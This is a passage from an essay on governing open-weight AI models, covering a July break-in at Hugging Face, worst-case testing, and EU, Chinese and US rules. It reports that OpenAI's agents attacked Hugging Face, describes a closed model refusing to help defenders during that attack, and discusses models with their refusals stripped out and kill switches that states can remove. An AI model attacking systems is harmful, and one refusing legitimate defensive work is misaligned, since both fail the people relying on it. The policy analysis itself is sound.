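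Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in was the best evidence for the defenders' case, and it was then only days old. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the closed model whose safeguards had got in the way was Anthropic's Fable 5, and that staff contained the attack "very quickly" with GLM-5.2.

This incident is a good example of a refusal hurting a defender instead of an attacker. It supports having some capable open model that defenders can run in an emergency, but it doesn't show that every new model should be open. GLM-5.2, which was already public, was good enough. Anthropic could also have solved the problem by approving Hugging Face in advance for security work, although a small organization might not think of applying until after an attack.

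The statement opposes prohibition and premature restrictions. Requiring developers to run a worst-case test before publishing a model would not prohibit anything, and they could still release most models. The signatories might object to the cost or the delay, but their argument about defenders is not an argument against the test. If anything, defenders would benefit from knowing, before attackers have the model, what it can do once its safety training is removed.

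### Rules in the EU, China and the United States

The EU comes closest to requiring such a test. Tse and colleagues write that the Code of Practice for its AI Act requires providers of openly licensed models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A person or company that modifies a model becomes its provider, and can take on these duties, if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That could cover a firm that sells a version trained for hacking. A foreign defence ministry that secretly removed a model's safety training is unlikely to register as its provider.

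**China** matters more than the EU for the strongest open models because Chinese companies make many of them. In a governance framework, its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues describe this as a recommendation about responsibilities that sets no capability level at which a company must keep its weights private. They also note that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload modified copies.

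**In the United States**, Congress had begun to take an interest by the spring of 2026. In late April, House members watched a demonstration of models with their refusals removed, hosted by a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. WXXI News reports that Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who attended, said he was frightened by how easily people could get such software on "kind of the black market". Thousands of these models are available on a public website. Ogles also said that people could use them to build weapons of mass destruction. That is the strong reading of premise 2, and watching a model answer forbidden questions can't establish it.

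The proposals that followed in July targeted other problems. AsiaOne reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, lawmakers proposed a law that would require a "kill switch" for AI models. A company could build one into a model on its own servers, but a state using published weights could remove the switch or run a copy that never contacts the developer.

The administration was also considering sanctions on Chinese companies that publish open models, over the alleged theft of American technology, and officials were weighing whether to restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States. Sanctions might make a company hesitate over its next release, particularly if it hopes to sell abroad. A domestic restriction would have prevented American defenders from using GLM-5.2 in an incident like the one at Hugging Face, while foreign militaries could still download it.
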